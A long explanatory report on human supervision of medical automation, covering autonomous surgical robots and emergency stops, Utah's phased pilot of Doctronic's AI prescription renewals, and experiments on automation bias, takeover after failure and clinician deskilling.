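The supervisor could stop the tool before it reached the vessel only at the slowest speed, and then only just. The robot's own delay adds to the distance the tool travels. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a lag of about 0.29 seconds in how its robot arm followed commands. If a stop command took as long, the tool in the middle row would travel almost 9 millimetres in that time. A dedicated emergency stop may well act faster, but no design can remove the human part of the delay.

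A robot could move slowly enough for a person to keep up. If the person needs 1.5 seconds to intervene, a 2-millimetre margin would limit the robot to about 1.3 millimetres per second. Krieger's group ran SRT-H slowly so that people could intervene, and it took about 41% longer than the one surgeon it was compared with. Saeidi and colleagues also kept STAR slow for safety, which is part of the reason it needed an hour for a job that took the surgeon 26 minutes. Slowness also has a drawback for the patient, who spends longer under anaesthetic.

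Slowing the robot down does not help a supervisor when the action itself is fast by nature. STAR's needle takes half a second to pass through the bowel, and the robot fires it during a pause in breathing that lasts just over a second. The needle would be through before a supervisor could see that it had started in the wrong place, so she can prevent a bad stitch only by withholding approval before the robot fires. Saeidi and colleagues plan to add a sensor that would check, without her, whether both layers are in the jaws.

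Limits that must act within the first second or so therefore have to be automatic. A robot can be built to stay inside a marked area, or to stop when it meets more resistance than expected. Yee and colleagues used several automatic limits in an experiment in which two robot arms removed the appendix from three of four live rabbits. The arms could not exceed 50 millimetres per second, although the surgeon's instruments had reached about 110 in the recordings from which the robot learned. Even at the lower speed a person would not have time to react, so the cutting current had separate protection. It could flow only if the software's request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the jaws of the cutting instrument were closed, the system was armed, and a safety switch under human control allowed it.

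Automatic limits are only as accurate as the information they rely on. If the surgeon registers a patient's thigh bone 3 millimetres from its true position, a milling robot's boundary will also be off by 3 millimetres. The robot could then cut in the wrong place without crossing the boundary, and no alarm would sound. The surgeon has the best chance of preventing this before cutting starts, when she can touch a few known points on the bone and compare them with the screen. Once the robot is moving, she is better placed to notice errors that build up over many seconds, such as a cut drifting off the plan.

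### Stopping and taking over

An emergency stop leaves the robot in its current position, which may be unsafe. A milling tool that stops turning does no more damage, but a gripper that freezes while pulling on an artery keeps pulling. If it lets go instead, the artery may spring back and tear. Designers therefore have to decide, for each task, what the robot should do in an emergency stop.

*Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree (2026)* describes a system that uses a magnet to steer a soft catheter into the small opening through which bile and pancreatic juice enter the gut. Doctors need hundreds of procedures to learn this step, and repeated attempts can inflame the pancreas. The doctor picks the target and starts the insertion, then watches while the robot lines up the catheter and pushes it in. If she interrupts, the robot goes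 into a safe hold. From there it can resume after a check, hand over to manual steering, or move the magnet out of the way so that people can reach the patient. She needs these options because the software that finds the opening detected it in only about three-quarters of cases on a mixture of artificial and animal images.

The surgeon's options after a stop vary between devices. STAR's supervisor interrupts the robot, nudges its position and restarts it, so most interventions are small. In the live pigs, the average adjustment was under 4 millimetres and the largest about 8. SRT-H's supervisor could stop the robot and complete the operation by hand on a da Vinci, which many surgeons already use, but would first have to find out which clips were in place and what each arm was holding. The person who took over Sheridan's experimental arm in the 1970s had a similar difficulty, because the controls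 and the arm were in different positions.

Staff can't take over from the CyberKnife and finish the treatment manually, because nobody can aim beams from 120 positions by hand and staff can't stand beside the patient while the beam is on. They can pause, correct the image or abandon the session. A treatment stopped partway is usually less urgent to deal with than an interrupted open operation because the patient has no wound, but the tumour has received only part of its dose.

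Like the control-room operators Bainbridge described, a surgeon may have to take over just when the job is hardest, and the robot may already have damaged the tissue.

### One task at a time

Surgeons are likely to hand over single tasks long before whole operations. Krieger compares the process to cars, which gained brake and parking assistance first. He expects robots to take on suction and holding tissue over the next few years, after the self-moving camera, but he expects steps like those of the gallbladder operation to take much longer to reach patients. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a 2026 review, gives a similar list for chest surgery but includes riskier tasks, such as sealing blood vessels and firing staplers. Breathing movements and nearby large vessels will probably delay them, according to the review.

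The rabbit appendectomies show why progress may be piecemeal. Yee and colleagues had built software to recognise the phase of the operation, but it failed with the endoscope they used on the live animals. Although the robot could grasp, lift and cut, the surgeon had to press a key to tell it when to move from each step to the next. Dividing the work this way also lets the supervisor check the result of each phase before the next begins.

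Each task given to the robot adds some supervision. In the live pigs, what Saeidi and colleagues recorded as task supervision took about 10 minutes per operation, or 40% of the time the surgeon took to sew the whole join in the control pig. The supervisor also had to pay attention for the rest of the hour. Faster robots and better sensors should reduce this time, but at present STAR's supervisor sews less and spends longer on the operation than a surgeon who sews the whole join.

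Krieger hopes that autonomy will help with growing caseloads and with operations late in the day, when a tired surgeon could watch the robot do some of the work and step in if necessary. This is the weakest part of his case. The person supervising STAR in the pigs made a correction about every eight or nine minutes, often enough to stay involved. A robot good enough for routine use might need one correction in several operations. The vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited suggest that even a rested person would struggle to watch such a machine closely for an hour, and the surgeon Krieger describes would already be tired.

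## Utah's trial of prescription renewal by AI

Utah has offered to relax, in stages, the supervision of Doctronic's software, which renews prescriptions for people with long-term illnesses. At first, physicians working for Doctronic approve every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. If that goes well, they will check renewals only after they have gone out, and eventually only a sample. The FDA once made a similar offer for the Sedasys sedation machine if two further studies went well, but nobody completed them.

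The pilot began in December 2025. Doctronic already ran a free medical chatbot and sold $39 video visits with doctors. Its software is the first in the United States to take part in prescription renewal decisions with a state's permission, and Utah's doctors have objected strongly.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes Doctronic's proposal to the state. Despite the title, the parties had signed the agreement in October 2025. A patient first proves their identity through an outside verification company and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the name, drug and dose, then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that pharmacies and prescribers use to exchange prescription records. If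 it finds one with a different dose, it escalates the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

Otherwise the software interviews the patient. It asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, new illnesses, other medicines and any blood tests that are due. It applies clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case. For example, a man who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for years and feels well should get his renewal. If he mentions that he has started fainting, the software should pass him to a physician.

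Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

The software can renew only drugs on an approved list of about 190, which includes antidepressants, contraceptives and drugs that prevent blood clots. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance such as an opioid. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video. Each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

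### What the state waived

Utah allows only licensed people to prescribe, which excludes software. The state's AI office can arrange for a company to test a product for a limited time without following some state rules, if the agency in charge of those rules agrees. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which granted the company three kinds of relief.

First, it will not penalise the software's renewals as unlicensed practice. Second, it will treat the software as meeting several telehealth rules as long as the software follows the agreed steps. Third, it will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, provided she has no direct contact with the patient or other health professionals.

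This last waiver matters most for supervision. A physician's name appears on every renewal, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for these physicians as "untouched". The written standards are unchanged, but the Division has agreed not to enforce several of them against physicians in this position. Once physicians review only a sample of renewals, their names will be on many prescriptions they have never seen.

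The relief covers only enforcement by the state. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must still obey federal law.

### Doctor or device

It is disputed whether Doctronic's software is a medical device. If it is, the FDA has authority over it regardless of what Utah agrees to. Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored the law behind the pilot, invoked the principle of "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, was less sure. He spoke of "devices — maybe you could call them devices" that claim to practise medicine, and said Utah would look after its own authority and let the FDA work out its position.

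In January the FDA declined to comment and said the matter fell outside its purview, according to Becker's account of a Politico report. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that by July the agency had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Neither is a formal ruling. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state, as it has with medical marijuana, or later decide that the software needs authorisation.

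The FDA's reported stance is hard to reconcile with its clearance of UpDoc, the insulin app, as a device. UpDoc's software talks to patients and applies a dosing rule chosen by each patient's clinician. Doctronic's software never changes a dose, but it decides whether a drug is still suitable for a patient, and no clinician has set a rule for that patient in advance.

### How the physicians step back

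The agreement divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Patients, under the original agreement | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal | Before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal | Afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases | Afterwards |

In phase one the physician is in the loop, at Level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, so the software is not yet an autonomous device. The pilot had not reached the stage described in January's news reports, in which an AI renews prescriptions "without physician involvement."

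In phase two, the software renews the prescription before a physician reviews it. A physician who disagrees can still telephone the patient or the pharmacy, and most unsuitable renewals of a long-term drug will do little harm within a day or two. But some could do harm quickly, such as renewing a drug that prevents clotting for someone who has begun to bleed. State officials have said the review must come "soon after" the prescription, but the agreement sets no deadline.

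In phase three, physicians do not review most renewals. Suppose the software handles 1,000 renewals a month, of which one is dangerous. A random sample of 5 to 10% would include a dangerous renewal only about once every 10 to 20 months. Sampling can therefore reveal common faults, but the state would depend on pharmacists, patients and reports of harm to find rare ones.

The state has since changed how the pilot moves from phase one to phase two. According to its FAQ, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and approval from the AI office. Becker's had already reported a threshold of 250 per class in January, although the signed agreement counts the first 250 patients overall. The newer rule is better because renewing many blood pressure prescriptions no longer qualifies the software to renew antidepressants unsupervised.

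It still has two weaknesses. It counts prescriptions instead of patients, and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says that many people come back for a second or third drug, so 250 prescriptions may represent far fewer than 250 people. The drug groups can also be broad. The approved list has a single heading for the class that includes low-dose aspirin and the class that includes apixaban, a powerful anticoagulant. If the groups follow those headings, the software could qualify to renew apixaban mainly on its record with safer drugs.

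The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no minimum score. Utah was stricter with its second renewal pilot, in which Legion Health renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with Legion's software in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

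Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic was still in phase one seven months into the pilot. Utah's FAQ, updated after the state announced further pilots in October 2026, still lists the move to phase two as needing approval, so phase one appears to be the current phase. The agreement's first twelve months ended in October, and any extension required a new decision by the AI office.

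Fierce Healthcare also reported that the company will check a 10% sample of cases in phase two. But the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, so either the report is mistaken or the plan has become much less strict.

### The first five months

Before the pilot, the main evidence for the software was a study, co-written by Doctronic's founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits. The software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its leading diagnosis matched in 81%. The study provides little support for automated renewals, because deciding how to treat a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug.

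In May 2026, the state published a data sheet on the trial's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as recent laboratory results, for the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% overly cautious.

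The first physician accepted 91% of the recommended renewals. When that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and at least one of the two was satisfied in 97% of recommended renewals. Some press accounts give this higher figure as the rate of agreement.

For 1,000 requests, the percentages work out as follows.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 720 |
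| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second was satisfied | 43 |
| Neither physician was satisfied | 22 |
| Software escalated the case | 280 |
| Physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Physician considered it overly cautious | 87 |

In about 6.5% of all requests (9% of 72%), the software would therefore have renewed a prescription when the first physician wanted more information. The figure is about 2.2% if only cases in which neither physician was satisfied are counted. Wanting a blood test result does not mean that the renewal would have harmed the patient, but without a physician, those patients would have received the drug without anyone asking for the result.

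The 91% is the better measure of agreement. The second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had doubted, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. A second physician might also have doubted some of the 655 renewals that the first accepted.

In a presentation titled State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the state told its medical board that physicians agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages can't confirm this because they don't show how often two physicians would agree on an ordinary request. Even the 97% would be below the pass mark for Legion Health, if the two pilots measure agreement in the same way.

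All the reviewers were physicians working with Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but gives no number, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. If there were 100 recommended renewals, for instance, 91% agreement would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%. The state has started an independent evaluation.

The physicians also based their judgements on information the software had gathered. If the software did not ask about a symptom, or the patient left out a drug, the reviewing physician might not know. She might also be inclined to accept a recommendation already on her screen, a risk that experiments on physician review of AI consultations can test more directly. A stronger check would have some patients repeat the interview with a physician who had not seen the first one.

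The software's caution is reassuring for now, and the state has said that it is not rushing to reduce it. But Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This could avoid some of the 87 unnecessary escalations per 1,000 requests, but the software could also approve some of the 193 requests that physicians thought it was right to escalate. The phase-one reviews would then be of a slightly different system from the one in use.

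### What 250 safe renewals can show

Suppose physicians review 250 renewals in one medication group and conclude that none would have caused serious harm. The true rate of serious harm could still be well above zero. When no case has a bad outcome, statisticians estimate the upper limit of the rate by dividing 3 by the number of cases, a method called the rule of three. For 250 renewals, the limit is 3/250, or 1.2%.

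The rule is based on the probability of seeing no serious harm by luck. If 1.2% of renewals were seriously harmful, each would have a 98.8% chance of being free of serious harm, and the chance that 250 in a row would be is 0.988^250, or about 5%. A higher rate of harm would make such a run even less likely, so we can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1.2%.

The 1.2% figure is an upper limit, and the real rate is probably far lower because most renewals are routine. But a rate of 1.2% would mean 120 serious harms in 10,000 renewals, which few physicians would accept. Another 1,000 clean reviews in phase two would lower the limit to 0.24%. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean reviews, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

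The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, which is not true of several prescriptions from the same patient. It further assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful renewal, but they cannot recognise a danger that the patient never mentioned. In phase one, a simple count of injured patients would be even weaker evidence, because physicians stop the renewals they consider unsafe.

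About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic also analysed the cases in which its software and physicians disagreed, and rated their risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside security test of the system found potential weaknesses that people could exploit by deliberately manipulating it, but the state concluded that existing safeguards greatly limit the danger to ordinary users.

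Physicians also approve harmful renewals, often after only glancing at the request. The most important figure is the difference between the software's rate of harm and the physicians' rate, which a pilot without a comparison group cannot measure.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April. Its members complained that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. They wrote that patients who keep renewing without such a review could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

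State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that the software had to ask about most of the things the board listed, and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory, but offered to share data and to involve it in judging future proposals. The officials and the board have since formed a joint working group.

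The state's answer is convincing for phase one, but it does much less to address the board's worry about the later phases, which are meant to end physician approval of renewals. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, raises the same concern in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review would become episodic instead of continuous.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine specialists and students, wrote to the board in June to express its own concern. It asked the board to press for strong safeguards, continued physician oversight and adherence to established standards of practice. Unlike the board's letter, the College's was mainly about the conditions under which AI should take part in renewals.

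### Renewing without the patient's record

Much of the clinical disagreement is about information the software does not have. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not the laboratory results, diagnoses and notes from recent visits that a full medical record would include. A patient taking metformin for diabetes may have developed kidney disease since the last prescription, and someone on an antidepressant may have a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder. In both cases the drug might no longer be suitable, and the patient might not think to mention the change.

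In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether to require access to a patient's full medical record. It noted that many ordinary renewals happen without that access. Telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah pharmacists can already supply a 30-day emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. A strict requirement would also exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

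As a compromise, the memo recommended requiring Doctronic to encourage patients, on their first or second visit, to share their records or have a free video appointment. Patients could decline both, but Doctronic would record the reason.

The office conceded that past records matter most in long-term illness, which weakens its comparison with emergency refills. It also argued that the approved list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is difficult to accept, because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests, and the memo itself proposed a blood test for patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list.

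The specific safeguards are more persuasive. For apixaban and two other drugs that prevent clots, the office wanted the software to ask about bleeding before every renewal and escalate if the patient reported any. It also wanted the first supply limited to 30 days, a physician visit at about 90 days, and recent laboratory results. Patients who repeatedly use prednisone, a steroid, would also need regular visits. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets, from the list.

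Doctronic argues that some risk is acceptable because missed medication also causes harm. Estimates cited in the memo link missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But Pavelle attributes only about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription. Part of that difficulty is cost, which quicker renewal does not reduce by much. Three months into the trial, the state had favourable anecdotes about round-the-clock access and support in several languages, but no robust evidence of benefit.

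### Liability and the widening of scope

In an analysis published in *JAMA Health Forum* in March, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. She also noted the limited evidence before launch and called for independent evaluation, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

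Doctronic's terms of service supported her concern about liability. In them, the company claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the AI office wrote that Doctronic was in practice exercising clinical judgement. It proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and exempting renewals from the limit on damages. The state later listed clearer liability terms among its changes to the pilot.

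The FAQ now states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. These rules make it more likely that an injured patient could recover damages, but they do not settle how a court would divide the blame between the company and a named prescriber who never saw the request. The prescriber's protection from state discipline would not stop a patient from suing her.

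Mello also worried about "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool without repeating the original scrutiny. Pavelle hopes to expand Doctronic's list to injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Under the agreement, the software can renew only the listed drugs, and any change to the approved proposal needs the state's written permission. Adjusting the software to escalate less often would be harder for an outsider to notice than adding a drug to the list.

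The state is also expanding its own programme, and in October 2026 it announced three more clinical pilots, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes. One renews prescriptions and another plans pelvic floor exercises. The third, from Nolla Health, uses software that can diagnose acne and write a new prescription for it, which goes well beyond renewal.

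These pilots have separate agreements, so they are not quite the unnoticed change that Mello feared. Some of their terms are also stricter than Doctronic's. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve each new prescription. To advance to the next stage, the software must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians and miss none of the warning signs that should make it stop. Nolla may prescribe only a few creams and gels, and only to adults without severe acne.

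Mello is now a member of the state's advisory group on healthcare AI, which has about 40 other proposals to consider. The state is looking at several long-term models for overseeing such systems, including licensing them somewhat as it licenses physicians. Doctronic's results will probably influence these decisions. They would be more useful if the state published the number of cases behind each percentage and had physicians outside the company review them.

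## Experiments on how well people supervise automation

Utah's plan for automated prescription renewals relies on physicians to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested how people take over when automation fails, respond to its wrong advice and review its work afterwards. They have also begun to measure whether clinicians lose skills when a machine does the work for them. Much of this research supports Bainbridge's argument that supervision is hard. However, many of the participants were students, many of the patients were actors or written cases, and researchers still disagree about whether the findings on takeover apply to trained professionals.

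### Taking over from failed automation

Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to make decisions, and then let the system fail. People who had lost situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and what would probably happen next) were slower to decide after the failure. They lost less of it if they had kept more control over the decisions, probably because people take in less when they only watch a system choose.

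Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A more automated system helps more while it works, but people cope worse when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder.

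Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment instead. In the table, +1 would mean that a measure always rose with more automation, and −1 that it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
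| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

This method measures the direction of a difference but not its size, so a slightly slower response counts as much as no response at all. The participants were students in all but four experiments.

The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared software for analysing information with software that also helps to choose an action, with a correlation of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. This suggests that a nurse would cope better with the failure of a pump that only displays a blood-pressure trend than with the failure of one that also chooses the rate. But the −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, which is too few to establish a threshold.

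### Licensed operators in simulated control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, looked for the same trade-off in four older studies that used nuclear power plant simulators. They had expected to find it, and in their subtitle they call the studies a "road to disillusionment".

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when a system failed. The researchers searched performance scores, videos and interviews for moments when an operator had lost track of the plant. They identified 17 probable cases and had experts examine them, but concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred. For a 1998 study, they tried to calculate the level of automation in six scenarios from records of what the machines and operators had done. They could get almost any ranking of the scenarios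 by changing the formula. Raters of medical devices can similarly put the same eye laser at Level 2 or Level 4.

The other two studies, both from 2002, tested software that automated operating procedures to different degrees. One used a simulator run by the French utility EDF. Routine work was more efficient with automated procedures, and more automation did not measurably affect situation awareness, workload or performance during failures. The participants were mostly engineers working alone, and they didn't have to use the software, so the study is weak evidence about control-room crews.

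The remaining study, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020), is the strongest because licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator. Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no effect on workload or on performance during failures.

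Wickens and colleagues replied that the automation in this study never failed. A valve in the plant's pressure relief system failed to close, but the procedure software kept working. The hospital equivalent is a patient who deteriorates while the pump works properly. More automation could well help a nurse in that situation and still leave her less prepared for a fault in the pump itself.

They had other objections too. The situation awareness test covered which plant measurements were important, not their current values. The study did not measure routine performance, and with only eight crews in each condition, it could easily have missed a real effect. The crews also reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect.

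These are serious objections, but they don't account for all the contrary evidence. Jamieson and Skraaning point to an earlier experiment with air traffic controllers in which the degree of automation had no effect on any of six measures, including performance after a failure. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, even when they disrupted the work, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But disrupting the work doesn't necessarily make the automation fail, so this experiment may have the same weakness as the nuclear one.

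Jamieson and Skraaning argue more generally that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks can't predict how people will perform in complex ones. Their argument would also count against applying nuclear results to medicine. The trade-off has reasonable support for novices doing simple tasks, but it remains an open question for professionals. None of these studies tested a clinician taking over a treatment.

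### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Medicine has more direct evidence on automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the main experiments. In the best-known one, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to give mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

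| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment can't show how often this happens in a clinic, because its fake AI was wrong in 30% of the test cases, far more often than products in use, and no patient depended on the readings.

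The same problem may arise with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases.

A missing alert can also mislead clinicians. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This looks more like complacency than acceptance of a wrong answer, because the AI had given no prompt for these cancers. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high share of AI errors.

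More recent experiments have used large language models. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult a model whenever they liked. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the model's answers to three of the cases. Those physicians reasoned less accurately than the others, although all 44 had completed a 20-hour course in using AI.

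*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 randomised simulation of breast imaging decisions, compared residents at two levels of training. The more advanced residents were much less susceptible to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). But the study had only 20 residents, who read text descriptions instead of images, so the size of this advantage is very uncertain. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, another randomised simulation, had an AI make suggestions while the physician was still questioning the patient. It also reports a sign of overreliance.

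Wrong advice can also do harm by leaving a physician's error uncorrected. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* describes physicians who diagnosed a case, saw a model's answer and then tried again. When the model's answer was biased, their second attempt was often no better than the first and sometimes worse. The estimated odds ratio was 46, but its confidence interval ran from about 6 to nearly 6,000, so it establishes little more than the direction of the effect. The physicians also tended to rate the biased answers poorly, so they may have sensed that something was wrong but been unable to work out the right diagnosis.

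*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites a larger simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made participants about ten times more likely (presumably in terms of odds) to decide correctly, but wrong advice lowered their accuracy below its level without AI. The net benefit of such advice therefore depends heavily on how often it is wrong.

Large trials in real patients are more encouraging. In the Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez summarises, AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. It also reduced the reading workload by 44%, and no more cancers were found between screening rounds than with standard reading. The Swedish radiologists may have been as susceptible to wrong prompts as the British ones, but the AI was evidently right often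 enough to outweigh any harm from this.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, AI can highlight possible adenomas on the video screen. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. In a multicentre randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when endoscopists who have worked with such a system work without it.

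Researchers examined records of 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In the three months before AI came into routine use, the endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection. Sánchez found no other study that measured this kind of deskilling directly.

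The study's main weakness is that all the endoscopists were exposed to AI at about the same time, so there was no comparison group that continued without it. Any other change between the two periods, such as in the season, staffing or kind of patient, could have caused the drop. For instance, if the centres began to reserve AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, the detection rate among the others would have fallen even if the endoscopists were as good as before.

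Even if AI caused the drop, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like. They may have got into the habit of waiting for the software to mark something, which a reminder or a few sessions without it might reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign centres to adopt AI now or later, then compare how well their endoscopists find adenomas without it. It should also follow trainees, who may never learn to find adenomas unaided.

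Deskilling matters only when clinicians work without the AI. If AI raises the detection rate by 14 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, a clinic would have a higher average detection rate than it had before AI as long as it used AI in more than about 30% of its colonoscopies. This calculation combines two studies with very different patients, so it is only a rough guide. But it suggests that a clinic with a reliable system should worry less about the average patient than about those examined when the system is down.

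### Doctors who review an AI's consultations

The experiments on wrong advice mostly tested people who were making a decision themselves, but a supervisor often reviews a decision that a machine has already drafted. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested this arrangement with g-AMIE, an experimental system from Google, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*.

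g-AMIE questions a patient by text but may not offer a diagnosis or advice. It then writes a medical note with its proposed diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A physician reads these later alongside the full transcript, edits them if necessary, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Nothing reaches the patient without approval, so the physician is still in the loop. But she sees the case only after the questioning is over, as a doctor does in retrospective review.

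Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career primary care physician. The human clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who or what had conducted each consultation.

| Outcome | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
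|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis correct, as an AI grader scored it | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Edits did not improve the diagnoses | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than holding a full text consultation. The saving is approximate because the time for full consultations came from an earlier study. Reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long.

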